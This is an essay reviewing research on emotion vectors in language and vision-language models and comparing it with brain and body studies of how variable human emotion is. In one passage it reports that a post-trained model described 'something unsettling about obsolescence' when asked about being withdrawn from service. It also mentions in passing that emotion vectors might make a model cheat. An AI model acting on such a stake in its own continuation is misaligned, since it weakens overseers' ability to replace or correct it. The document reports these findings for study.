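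Jeong then asked whether models that behave differently also arrange emotions differently. When a user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen 2.5 1.5B abandoned its correct answer in 80% of conversations, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 20%. Their arrangements of emotions still had a correlation of 0.81, about average for the set. Jeong concludes that the difference in behaviour arises downstream of the emotion representation.

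That may be right, but the test is weak. It used only one pair of models, and there was little reason to expect the angle between the "gloomy" and "proud" vectors to determine whether a model sticks to its facts. The arrangement of the vectors also doesn't show how strongly each one is active while the user is pressuring the model, which could differ greatly between the two models.

The exception was the base version of Gemma 3 1B, whose arrangement had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.25 with every other model, including its own instruction-tuned version (0.19). Jeong calls this representation immature and suggests that post-training organised it. But the base model's activations were nearly all parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.997 across twenty unrelated sentences such as "Today is Tuesday" and "Paris is the capital of France". In the later half of the network, the calculations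 failed altogether at the numerical precision Jeong used. Jeong acknowledges that the low precision may explain some of the odd results, so this model can't show much about what small networks lack.

The arrangement of emotions is therefore similar across models, at least when the models read the same texts. It is still unclear how much of that agreement comes from the texts' vocabulary. Hollowell proposes repeating the embedding baseline with an unrelated model's embeddings, which would help answer this.

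### Other stories and other layers

If the vectors depend on the texts, they should change when a different model writes the stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two open models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then processed both sets. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

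| Model reading | Stories by | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus 8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence was detectable regardless of the stories' source. The arousal correlation was about twice as high or more with Gemma's stories for both models that read them, so the difference isn't simply due to a model recognising emotion better in its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of excitement, but they haven't checked. Choosing the best layer also inflates all of these figures somewhat.

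In Apertus, the first component had almost no correlation with valence in the first half of the network, but the correlation exceeded 0.60 by layer 21. Gemma 4, which was given Apertus's stories, had the opposite pattern, with a high correlation around layers 13 to 16 that fell close to zero by layer 18. Yet the overall arrangement of emotions in Gemma 4 changed only gradually, with a CKA of at least 0.73 between any two layers.

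Valence can seem to disappear even when the arrangement of the emotion vectors stays the same, because the first principal component is only the direction in which the vectors vary most. Suppose valence accounts for 25% of the variance at one layer and another difference accounts for 24%. If the other difference grows to 26% at the next layer, it becomes the first component and valence becomes the second, even though the model still represents valence.

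Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the valence direction across layers and found it much less stable than the arrangement of the emotions. When Apertus processed its own stories, the cosine similarity between the valence directions of any two layers never exceeded 0.49. The arrangement can still be stable, because rotating all the emotion vectors together changes the valence direction but not the distances between emotions. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent rotation in Apertus may be noise, since there were only nine stories per emotion.

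Some change in an emotion vector's direction between layers is unsurprising, even though each layer only adds to the residual stream. Hollowell found that the average length of the activations in Gemma 2 27B grew from about 940 at the first layer to 19,400 at layer 31. Anything the first layers added would be a small part of the total by then unless later layers reinforced it. Researchers who find a fear vector at one layer can't assume that it will work at a distant layer.

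### Human writing and other languages

Stories that a language model writes on request are cleaner than most human writing. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) averaged the activations for each emotion, first on neutral sentences that a model had rewritten in different emotional tones, then on eight collections of human writing in English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French. The collections included tweets, news headlines, YouTube comments, children's reading material and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

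For a given emotion, the average vectors from human writing and from the rewritten sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model. The similarities were nearly as high in the other languages as in English. Interpreting them also requires knowing how similar the vectors for mismatched emotions are. If fear in tweets and joy in rewritten sentences also had a similarity of 0.8, then a similarity of 0.9 for fear in both would mean fairly little.

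Individual texts were harder to classify, and linear classifiers in the space of the rewritten sentences identified the emotion in human writing only 39% to 47% of the time. The average of thousands of tweets can point in the right direction even when most of the tweets lie far from that average. Human labels are also noisy, and in Choi and Weber's test even Llama 3 70B gave the labelled emotion for only 21.3% of Reddit comments.

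The distances between emotions were preserved less well than the averages. In the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2, about half of the layers severely stretched or squeezed these distances. Reichman and colleagues therefore claim that the directions recur, but not the exact geometry.

Their second component had fear and sadness at one end and happiness and surprise at the other. They interpret it as dominance, or how much in control a person feels. Arousal again didn't seem to come second, but fourth. With only nine emotions to rank, several labels could fit the same order, but this is another reason not to expect arousal to be the second component every time.

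They also trained a small network to shift activations within this space towards a chosen emotion. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the share of English texts that the model labelled with that emotion from 9% to 83%, and from 8% to 84% in the other languages. This shows that shifts within the space can control the model's judgement in many languages, but it is weaker evidence that the averages would do so on their own, because the network was trained to produce this result.

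Two later studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether emotion vectors recur across languages. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors built from English, German, Chinese, Spanish and Russian pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3 8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B. But these vectors are used to make a model detect emotions, so they may represent the detection task, which is the same in every language, more than emotions such as fear or joy.

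*Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) covers four speech-processing models and twelve languages. When the researchers identified the most emotion-sensitive neurons in each language separately, the lists barely overlapped, and more data from a single language didn't help much. By pooling evidence from several languages, they could find neurons with similar effects across those languages.

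Lists of the top neurons for an emotion can barely overlap even when the emotion's direction is shared. Reichman and colleagues found that, in an average layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 75% of neurons could separate a given basic emotion from the others with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance. If thousands of neurons carry nearly the same amount of information, small differences in measurement determine which few hundred rank highest. Speech may also differ from text, because tone of voice carries much of the emotion and languages use it differently. The evidence that broad emotional directions recur across written languages is fairly good, but the evidence that individual neurons do is poor.

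### From words to pictures

Researchers looked for named emotions in vision networks before most of the work on language models. In 2019 Philip Kragel and colleagues made EmoNet from AlexNet, a network that had learned to recognise objects in photographs. They retrained only the last layer, so that it sorted images into 20 emotion categories. The features that AlexNet used to recognise objects evidently contained a good deal of information about emotion. This makes sense, since different objects, such as spiders and birthday cakes, tend to evoke different emotions. But the 20 categories came from people's labels, so EmoNet is not evidence that AlexNet had learned those categories by itself.

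In 2024 Peng Liu and colleagues studied object-recognition networks without retraining them on emotions. They found units that responded selectively to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures, and disabling those units made it harder to recognise the pictures' emotional content from the network's activity. These networks had not been trained on emotion words, so text isn't the only possible source of such a distinction. However, the researchers found a distinction only in valence, not between emotions such as fear and anger.

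Current vision-language models take in both words and pictures, so researchers can directly compare the emotion vectors from each. Bohao Xing and colleagues, in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, made vectors for Ekman's six emotions in three such models, each with about 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of stories, two collections of photographs of real faces, and generated images of faces and of emotional scenes.

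The arrangement of the emotion vectors depended more on their source than on the model. The median correlation between arrangements was 0.95 for two models using the same source and 0.66 for one model using two different sources. In the vectors from one photograph collection, disgust was near happiness and fear was near anger, while in those from most of the other sources, disgust was near anger and fear was near surprise. Jeong had also found that the extraction method mattered more than the model.

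Within one model, the story vector and the picture vector for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, so by this measure the vectors barely recur. But adding either one while the model processed a picture of a face had much the same effect. In Qwen3-VL, a picture vector raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 4.96, making it about 140 times as likely, and lowered the log-probabilities of the other five. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

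Such different vectors can have similar effects if they share a part that matters and differ in parts that don't. Suppose that

v_story = s u + r_story and v_picture = s u + r_picture

where both vectors have length 1, u is a shared direction of length 1, and the two remainders are at right angles to u and to each other. The cosine similarity between the vectors is then s². If s is 0.5, the similarity is only 0.25, although the shared part is half as long as each vector.

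Xing and colleagues aligned the three models, averaged each emotion's vectors over all models and sources, and took the space spanned by the differences between the six averages. The part of a Qwen3-VL vector inside this space steered the model slightly more strongly than the whole vector did, and the part outside had very little effect. Judging recurrence by cosine similarity could therefore be misleading, because most of a vector's length may come from its source and have almost no effect on the model.

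Moving a vector between models takes an extra step. Xing and colleagues showed the same 3,000 ordinary photographs to Ministral 3 and Qwen3-VL, then found the rotation R that best turned one model's activations into the other's:

R = the rotation that minimises ‖XR − Y‖

Here X and Y are tables of activations with one row for each photograph. Adding Ministral's emotion vectors directly to Qwen3-VL had essentially no selective effect. After applying the rotation R, adding them raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 3.33, about two thirds of the increase from Qwen3-VL's own vectors. A rotation based on neutral faces increased it by 4.11. The shared vectors also steered two sizes of Gemma 3, neither of which had contributed to them.

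This is the best evidence so far that emotion vectors recur in their effects as well as their arrangement. The researchers derived the rotation from photographs chosen without regard to emotion, so they had not fitted it to make fear match fear. Steering was also fairly specific, changing Qwen3-VL's judgement of a face's emotion in 47% of images and its judgement of gender in 2%. But the main test measured how a model recognizes emotion in faces, so it doesn't show whether a transplanted "desperate" vector would make a model cheat. The test also used six well-separated emotions, which is easier than using 171.

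### Before and after post-training

A base model and the assistant made from it share a coordinate system, so they should be easier to compare. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 and its base model at the token before the reply. The two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral questions and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. The changes in the readings after post-training correlated at 0.90 between the two kinds of question, so the training seems to have shifted the model's emotional tone in much the same way whatever the subject.

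The shift was towards quieter and less pleasant emotions. Readings for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" rose, while those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" fell. When a user asked how the model felt about possibly being withdrawn from service, the base model replied that it had no strong sense of self-preservation. The post-trained model wrote that if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence", and its "brooding" reading was much higher than the base model's.

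These correlations can't show that the emotion vectors themselves stayed the same, because the team used one set of vectors for both models. Suppose that the post-trained model represents fear along (1, 0) and the base model represents it along (0.6, 0.8), and that three prompts contain 1, 2 and 5 units of fear. The activations are then

- post-trained: (1, 0), (2, 0), (5, 0)
- base: (0.6, 0.8), (1.2, 1.6), (3, 4)

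The post-trained model's fear vector gives readings of 1, 2 and 5 in its own model and 0.6, 1.2 and 3 in the base model. The correlation between the two sets of readings is 1, even though the direction has turned by 53 degrees. A low correlation would also be ambiguous, because the model might keep the same direction for fear but activate it on different prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they assumed the vectors kept their meaning and did not try to measure whether the directions had changed.

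Jeong extracted vectors separately from the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model. In every model except Gemma 3 1B, the emotion vectors were arranged nearly the same way in both versions, with correlations between 0.918 and 0.985. This is better evidence that post-training preserves the arrangement of emotions. But the comparison uses only the angles between vectors, and in the example above all the vectors could rotate together by 53 degrees without changing those angles.

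*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) makes the comparison Hollowell calls for between base and instruction-tuned models, using Gemma 2 at three sizes. The researchers predicted in advance that tuning would raise the correlations with human valence and arousal ratings, and decided to ignore any change smaller than 0.15. The correlation for valence rose by 0.056 and the one for arousal fell by 0.083, and neither change was statistically significant. They caution that a change below their threshold doesn't mean tuning had no effect, and it did alter the geometry by small, consistent amounts, more in the later layers than in the early ones. Sofroniew and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Claude's readings, which makes sense if post-training mostly affects how a model prepares its reply.

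Most evidence that a direction itself survives training concerns valence. Berg and Kaiser found nearly the same valence vector at every stage of OLMo's training, and Han and colleagues' reward and punishment vectors worked in base models that had not been trained on the maze. For fear or anger, researchers could extract a vector from each of two versions of a model and compute their cosine similarity without first fitting a rotation. If the similarity for fear were 0.6, a monitor built from one version would register only 60% of the fear in the other.

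## How variable emotion is in brains and bodies

Goldenberg and Gross regard the consistency of Claude's fear vector as a reason to doubt that it is an emotion, because brain activity during human fear differs between people and between occasions. Psychologists have long argued about how large these differences are and what they mean. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, call the two main positions the fingerprint hypothesis and the population hypothesis.

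Basic emotion theorists hold that each emotion has its own signature, an idea called the fingerprint hypothesis. They think this signature can vary between episodes and still identify the emotion, as a smudged fingerprint still identifies one person. They attribute most of the differences between episodes of anger, for example, to weak laboratory methods, measurement error or people's efforts to control themselves.

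Barrett and other constructionists hold the population hypothesis, according to which anger is like a biological species: instances of anger vary and need not share any one physical feature. An angry person may shout, cry, smile or keep very still, and these behaviors place different demands on the heart and lungs.

### Brain regions

Neuroscientists have often assigned emotions to particular parts of the brain, with fear in the amygdala, disgust in the anterior insula, anger in the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness in the anterior cingulate cortex. The evidence was strongest for the amygdala, which supports the changes in heart rate and blood pressure that occur when a rat freezes at a tone it has learned to associate with a shock. One patient with damage to both amygdalae reported no fear even when close to snakes and spiders.

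*The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012) tested these pairings by combining brain-imaging studies published between 1990 and 2007. In these studies, volunteers either experienced fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness or perceived it in someone else, and researchers compared their brain activity with that in a neutral condition. Lindquist and colleagues looked for regions that responded consistently to only one emotion.

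They found no brain region that responded to only one emotion. The amygdala was especially likely to be active when people perceived fear in others, but not when they were afraid themselves. It responded more consistently to the experience of disgust. The insula responded to anger as well as disgust. The orbitofrontal cortex generally responded more to disgust than to anger, although one analysis linked its left side to the experience of anger. The anterior cingulate did not respond more to sadness than to other emotions.

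Lindquist and colleagues suggest that the amygdala responds to anything new or important that a person perceives, which would explain why unfamiliar and disgusting pictures activate it. It would also explain why, in other studies, amygdala activity fell while people prepared to give a speech. Public speaking frightens many people, but someone preparing a speech has nothing alarming to look at.

Responding to one emotion alone is a demanding standard, however. Suppose that the amygdala is active in 40% of studies of fear and 20% of studies of each of the other four emotions. It fails the test, although it is twice as likely to be active for fear. If all five emotions are equally common, the probability that a study with an active amygdala concerns fear is

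0.4 / (0.4 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.33

This is better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time, but it would still be wrong two times out of three. One researcher could reasonably describe such a region as involved in fear, and another could say it isn't a fear region.

This helps explain how earlier researchers drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. In 2010, Vytal and Hamann combined imaging studies and concluded that basic emotions have discrete neural correlates. According to the Penn State textbook chapter *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, they found that fear consistently activated both amygdalae, the right insula and the right cerebellum.

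The choice of comparison matters too. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (2017) reports that Lindquist and colleagues compared each emotion with the average of the other four. A region that separates fear from sadness, but not from disgust, might not stand out in this comparison.

Lindquist's meta-analysis found no brain region that responded to only one emotion, but some regions did respond more consistently to certain emotions. Goldenberg and Gross therefore go slightly too far when they cite it as showing that emotions have no consistent or specific activation in distinct regions. Lindquist and colleagues also acknowledge that their data could miss smaller or faster circuits that are specific to an emotion, because brain imaging averages over many neurons and several seconds.

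### Bodies

Siegel and colleagues similarly analyzed the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and other functions that people don't normally control. They combined 202 laboratory studies, with 8,443 healthy adults in total, that used films, memories, harassment and other methods to produce an emotion. For each study, they calculated how far each bodily measure moved from its resting level. The table shows which measures rose reliably on average. A dash means that the measure didn't reliably rise or that too few studies measured it.

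| | Heart rate | Systolic blood pressure | Diastolic blood pressure | Breathing rate | Bursts of sweating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | rose | rose | rose | rose | rose |
| Fear | rose | rose | – | rose | rose |
| Happiness | rose | – | rose | rose | rose |
| Sadness | rose | rose | rose | rose | – |
| Disgust | – | – | – | – | rose |
| Neutral task | – | rose | – | – | – |

A person whose heart and breathing have both sped up could be angry, afraid, happy or sad. Even tasks meant to produce no emotion raised systolic blood pressure. Siegel and colleagues found that the size of the bodily changes didn't clearly separate the emotions either.

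They also measured how much the studies of a single emotion disagreed. Some disagreement is inevitable, because every study samples different people. If k studies find effects d₁ to dₖ, with a weighted average of d̄ and more weight w for the more precise studies, then

Q = w₁(d₁ − d̄)² + … + wₖ(dₖ − d̄)²

H² = Q / (k − 1) and I² = (H² − 1) / H²

If the studies differed only through sampling error, Q would be about k − 1 and I² would be about zero. For example, 21 studies with a Q of 40 would have an H² of 2 and an I² of 50%, so half of the variation would reflect real differences between the studies. I² was 30% or more in about half of the combinations of emotion and bodily measure that had enough data. The method of producing the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of this variation.

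Publication bias may make even the average changes look larger than they are. When Siegel and colleagues assumed that journals strongly favoured significant results, the average effect fell by 26% for fear and 53% for sadness.

These results are strong evidence against a simple fingerprint in the usual laboratory measures. They support the population hypothesis, that the body varies because people in different situations need to do different things, less directly. To test it, researchers would have to vary the situation systematically, and Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that few had done so. Robert Levenson, who defends bodily fingerprints, suggests that laboratory methods may be too weak to produce them, and that they would appear in the stronger emotions of everyday life.

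A fingerprint might also consist of a combination of measures. Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier to look for such combinations, but it labelled other emotions as anger nearly as often as it recognised anger. This was a poor test, since most of the studies had taken fewer than half the measures and the researchers had to estimate the missing values.

Individual experiments have found bodily differences between emotions, but these differences are hard to reproduce. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) reports bodily states that occurred more often during some emotional film clips than others, although all participants were healthy older adults who saw the clips in the same order. Siegel and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same films and music. In each, combinations of bodily changes distinguished the emotions, but the combinations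 for a given emotion differed between the two.

Broader properties of emotion may be easier to measure. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* links heart rate and the startle reflex to valence, and sweating and pupil size to arousal. But heart rate may not be a reliable measure of valence, because in the table it rose for happiness as well as for three unpleasant emotions.

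### Patterns across the whole brain

An emotion without a region of its own might still have a distinctive pattern of activity across many regions. Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, looked for such patterns in 148 imaging studies with 2,159 participants. Their data were the locations where each study had reported peaks of activity. From these, they estimated how likely each of five emotions was to produce peaks in each part of the brain, and in which combinations. They could then work backwards from the peaks in a new study:

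P(emotion | peaks) = P(peaks | emotion) / [sum of P(peaks | emotion) over all five emotions]

The formula assumes that the five emotions are equally likely beforehand. To test the model, Wager and colleagues left out one study at a time, fitted the model to the others and predicted the emotion in the missing study. The predictions were right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 43% for anger to 86% for fear. Two standard classifiers were right only 35% and 33% of the time on the same data, which suggests that much of the information may lie in how activity in different regions is related.

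The model's accuracy fell only to 61% when Wager and colleagues controlled for the method experimenters used to produce each emotion. Without this control, the model might have been detecting the method rather than the emotion. About 90% of the fear studies used visual images, compared with 50% of the sadness studies, and looking at pictures has its own effects on the brain. The type of stimulus alone, such as faces or films, predicted the emotion 32% of the time.

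The patterns spanned the cortex and deeper structures, and regions such as the amygdala and insula were likely to be active for all five emotions. Wager and colleagues conclude that their results are incompatible with theories in which each emotion has a dedicated brain system, and think they fit constructionist theories, in which emotions combine memory, perception, motivation and other general processes. Barrett and Wager coauthored both this study and Lindquist's, so the researchers who found that emotions can be told apart this well were not hoping to find fingerprints.

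Other teams have trained classifiers on the brain activity of individual volunteers. Kragel and LaBar used films and music to produce seven emotional states in 32 people. Saarimäki and colleagues used films and imagined situations, and later tested fifteen categories in 25 people. These classifiers also did better than chance.

However, *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (Azari, Westlin and colleagues, 2020) points out that the patterns for a given emotion differ from study to study. Small samples and different ways of processing the scans could explain some of this variation, as could real differences between fear during a film and fear of something imagined.

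### What a successful classifier shows

Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett argued in 2016 that the pattern a classifier learns for fear need not be a state the brain is in during fear, and used a mathematical simulation to show why. Siegel and colleagues illustrate the point with the average middle-class American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014 even though no actual family has 3.13 members.

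A small example shows how a classifier can be perfect without finding anything that two episodes share. Suppose a brain has six regions, and each episode of fear or anger activates just one of them:

- fear of heights: (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- fear of spiders: (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- fear of an audience: (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)
- anger at a driver: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0)
- anger at a friend: (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0)
- anger at a delay: (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

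The average pattern for fear is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting the average for anger gives the weights (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓). With these weights, every episode of fear scores +⅓ and every episode of anger scores −⅓, so the classifier is always right. But no episode has the average pattern for fear, and fear of heights is no more similar to fear of spiders than to anger at a driver.

The argument shows that fingerprint theorists can't infer a shared brain state from a classifier's accuracy alone. It doesn't rule out a shared state, since a classifier would do equally well if all three fears activated the same region. Even in the example, the first three regions respond only to fear. A basic emotion theorist could reply that these regions form a fear system with several parts, and that an experimenter who kept finding the same parts would have learned something about fear.

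Testing the classifier on a new kind of fear would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose a researcher trains it only on fear of heights and the three kinds of anger, and sets the dividing line halfway between their average scores. The weights are now (1, 0, 0, −⅓, −⅓, −⅓). Fear of heights scores 1, anger scores −⅓ and the dividing line is at ⅓. Fear of spiders scores 0, so the classifier labels it anger. If all three fears had activated the same region, it would have classified fear of spiders correctly without being trained on it.

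### Heights, spiders and other people

Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*. They scanned 21 people who watched roughly 20-second clips of heights, spiders or social encounters and rated their fear after each one. The social threats included public speaking and confrontations with the police, according to Northeastern University's account of the study. The researchers used a searchlight analysis, which examines one small area of the brain at a time, to find where patterns of activity predicted the ratings and whether the same patterns predicted all three kinds of fear.

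According to *Spiders or heights?*, Scimex's summary of the study, the patterns that predicted fear differed between the three situations. This is more direct evidence for variability than a meta-analysis can offer, because the same people experienced all three kinds of fear in the same scanner. But 21 people is a small sample, and an analysis of small neighbourhoods can't detect a pattern that is only visible across the whole brain.

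Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, did find a whole-brain pattern that predicted how afraid people said they were. They developed it with 67 people, and it also worked in separate groups of 20 and 31. It needed many regions, including the prefrontal cortex, the insula and the amygdala. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, because the pattern came from fear that people felt while looking at pictures, and a pattern that works in new groups of people may not work for other kinds of fear.

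*A neural signature for the subjective experience of threat anticipation under uncertainty* (2024) developed a whole-brain pattern for the anxiety people feel while waiting for something bad that may or may not happen, and tested whether it also predicts fear. The pattern's output correlated at 0.57 with people's ratings of anxiety, but only at 0.23 with their ratings of fear while they looked at pictures. The pattern for fear predicted fear better than the anxiety pattern did.

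The anxiety pattern predicted general unpleasant feeling, with a correlation of 0.22, about as well as it predicted fear. Anxious waiting and fear may therefore share little more than being unpleasant, much as the valence-first view of emotion vectors would suggest.

### Letting the data form their own groups

All of these classifiers were trained on emotion labels that the experimenters chose or the participants supplied. A classifier trained to separate fear from happiness can't show whether the brain divides experiences in some other way. Azari and colleagues therefore used three datasets to compare classifiers with clustering, which groups similar measurements without using the labels.

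The first set came from 16 people who lay in a scanner and imagined themselves in 180 frightening, happy or sad situations. A classifier identified the intended emotion 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The clustering method estimated the number of groups from each person's data. It found one group for eight people, two groups for six people and three groups for two people. When it found more than one group, each group mixed the three emotions, and the groups didn't match how pleasant or activating the situations were either.

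The second set came from 46 people who wore sensors in everyday life for 14 days. Their phones prompted them when their heart rate changed markedly while they were not moving, and they described what they were feeling in their own words. A classifier that used only heart and circulation measurements was right 47% of the time when predicting which of a person's three most common emotion words applied, which was better than chance. The number of clusters again varied from person to person, and the same word appeared in several clusters.

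The third set contained people's ratings of 2,185 film clips on 14 scales, such as pleasantness, effort and safety. A classifier used the ratings to identify which of nine emotions people most often reported for each clip. It was right 47% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The clustering method found only three groups, one of which contained clips that people associated with awe, nostalgia and sexual desire.

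In all three cases, the measurements contained some information about the emotion labels, but the labels didn't match the most natural groups in the data. This is evidence against fear and sadness being as obviously distinct in the brain as cats and dogs are in photographs. It is weaker evidence that the categories are absent altogether, because clustering finds the largest differences in the data. In a brain scan, these might be due to how attentively someone listened or how vividly they imagined the scene.

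Azari and colleagues allow for this possibility. They checked that their method could find emotion groups in artificial brain data, even when it was very noisy, but they had built clear categories into that data. For the eight people with a single cluster, the method found no divisions, so it can't show that their brains divided experience differently from the emotion words.

Wager and colleagues correctly identified the emotion in about 66% of studies with five emotions to choose from, whereas Azari and colleagues did so in about 46% of single episodes with only three. The methods differ in many ways, but one difference is that a published study averages over many people and moments. If episodes vary a great deal around a typical pattern, an emotion should be much easier to recognise from that average than from a single episode.

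### Circuits for defence

Animal research provides some of the best evidence for dedicated mechanisms. Neuroscientists have traced specific circuits for freezing, fleeing, aggression and the pursuit of rewards, and they can test what a circuit does by stimulating or damaging it. For example, electrical stimulation of the amygdala can make a rat retreat. Such experiments provide much stronger evidence of causation than correlations from brain scans.

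Constructionists accept that these circuits exist but say they are circuits for behaviour, not for emotion. A threatened rat may freeze, run away or kick its bedding towards the danger. Some of its responses, such as avoiding a place where it met a threat, don't depend on the amygdala. People can also withdraw in anger, not only in fear. If each action has its own circuit and fear can lead to several actions, none of these circuits is the circuit for fear.

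A basic emotion theorist might answer that freezing, fleeing and kicking bedding are all responses to danger, and that something, possibly a state of fear, has to determine which one occurs. Brain imaging is unlikely to settle this in people. The periaqueductal grey, a small structure in the midbrain, helps to control freezing, fleeing and calling out, and Lindquist and colleagues concede that testing for specific circuits there with a scanner is practically impossible. The absence of a fear region in their meta-analysis is therefore only weak evidence against a fear circuit so small.

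### A map of emotion knowledge

A study from November 2026 found a representation of emotion in the human brain that was stable in one important respect. Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, looked for something like the map that animals use to find their way around. As a rat explores a room, certain neurons called grid cells each fire at many places, and these places form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. Movement along the main directions of the grid, which are 60 degrees apart, should produce a slightly different signal from movement between them. With a direction of movement θ and a grid turned by an angle φ, the signal is roughly

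signal = b₀ + b₁ cos(6(θ − φ))

which rises and falls six times in a full circle. Researchers can look for this sixfold rhythm with a brain scanner, without recording from individual cells.

In Ma and Kragel's experiment, people moved through a space of emotions by following faces that gradually changed expression, or sequences of phrases. The axes of the space were valence and arousal, much as in Russell's circle, so a change from calm to excited would be a move in a different direction from a change from calm to miserable. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline, showed the sixfold rhythm. The representation carried over between faces and phrases, so it can't have depended only on what people saw. Signals in the same region that reflected distance through the space also predicted people's judgements trial by trial.

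This is evidence that the brain can represent emotions consistently across quite different materials. But the participants were keeping track of emotions in faces and words and did not need to feel them, so the grid concerns what people know about emotion, such as where terror lies between calm and misery.

The result also doesn't clearly favour either side. It supports Russell's two dimensions as a way of organising emotion concepts, but constructionists also expect people to have organised knowledge of emotion, because they think people use it to make sense of their bodily feelings. Lindquist and colleagues had already listed the ventromedial prefrontal cortex among the regions involved in this process. A stable map of emotion concepts could therefore exist alongside large differences between episodes of fear.

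### Where the disagreement remains

Researchers can predict emotion categories from brain activity better than chance, especially when they average over many people, but that activity also varies with the person, the situation and the occasion. Both sides can accept these findings. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a prototype view, on which episodes of fear vary but each emotion still has a typical pattern that identifies it. Constructionists accept that there is an average pattern, but regard it as a statistical summary that may not match any actual episode.

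To decide between these views, researchers would need to record many episodes of fear in the same person, in situations that call for running, hiding, fighting and keeping still. If the same pattern appeared in most of these episodes, but rarely in anger or excitement, that would be good evidence for the prototype view. If the pattern instead depended on what the person was about to do, whatever the emotion, the constructionist view would explain the results better.

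## What variable biology implies for the search in networks

Human brain activity during fear differs between people and occasions. Goldenberg and Gross think this is because people assemble each emotion anew by appraising the situation. Claude's fear vector is consistent, so they conclude that it looks more like "a learned semantic representation", roughly the meaning of the word "fear", than like an emotional process.

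They also argue, more modestly, that anyone who treats distinct vectors as evidence of distinct emotional states is relying on the fingerprint hypothesis, which the brain evidence has weakened. The warning is fair, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't depend on that inference. They interpret the vectors as concepts of emotion, and they base their case for functional emotions on how the vectors affect behaviour. The harder question is whether a vector's consistency counts against it being part of an emotion.

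### Whether the premise carries over

Goldenberg and Gross treat two kinds of variation as one. The first is in which emotion an event causes, since the same event can frighten one person and excite another. The second, which the brain studies concern, is in how much fear itself varies once someone is afraid. A system could have plenty of the first and none of the second. The reading on Claude's "terrified" vector depended on whether a cheerful user had taken 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, which looks like flexible appraisal, but the vector's direction stayed the same.

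Claude's representation of fear would look more consistent than that of a group of people even if it varied as much as one person's does. Brain researchers study many people, whose brains are wired differently, through a scanner that adds noise, while Sofroniew and colleagues studied one model and could read its activations exactly.

Fiction may well describe fear more uniformly than people experience it. Human episodes of fear may have little in common physically, but people call them all "fear" and often describe them in similar ways. Claude wrote every story used to derive its fear vector in response to the word "afraid". Hollowell's fear-related vectors often peaked on the same descriptions of racing hearts, although real hearts also speed up in anger and happiness. A network could therefore learn a uniform picture of fear from authors whose own fears were quite varied.

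This partly supports Goldenberg and Gross, because it attributes the consistency to what people know and write about fear. But it also weakens their inference, because a network trained on such text would probably have a consistent fear vector whether or not that vector also worked like an emotion. The consistency is therefore poor evidence for or against the vector working like one.

### What an average can hide

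The argument also assumes that the vector shows Claude's representation of fear to be uniform. It doesn't. As with the brain classifiers, an average can detect every kind of fear even if no two kinds have anything in common. Suppose a network with only three numbers represents three fears like this:

- fear of heights: (1, 0, 0)
- fear of snakes: (0, 1, 0)
- fear of being judged: (0, 0, 1)

Any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0, so they share nothing. Their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and the similarity of each fear to that average is

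⅓ / (1 × 1/√3) = 1/√3 ≈ 0.58

A probe built from the average detects fear of heights, snakes and being judged, and a researcher might well call it the network's fear vector. If the researcher builds the probe from heights and snakes alone, it becomes (½, ½, 0), and fear of being judged scores 0.

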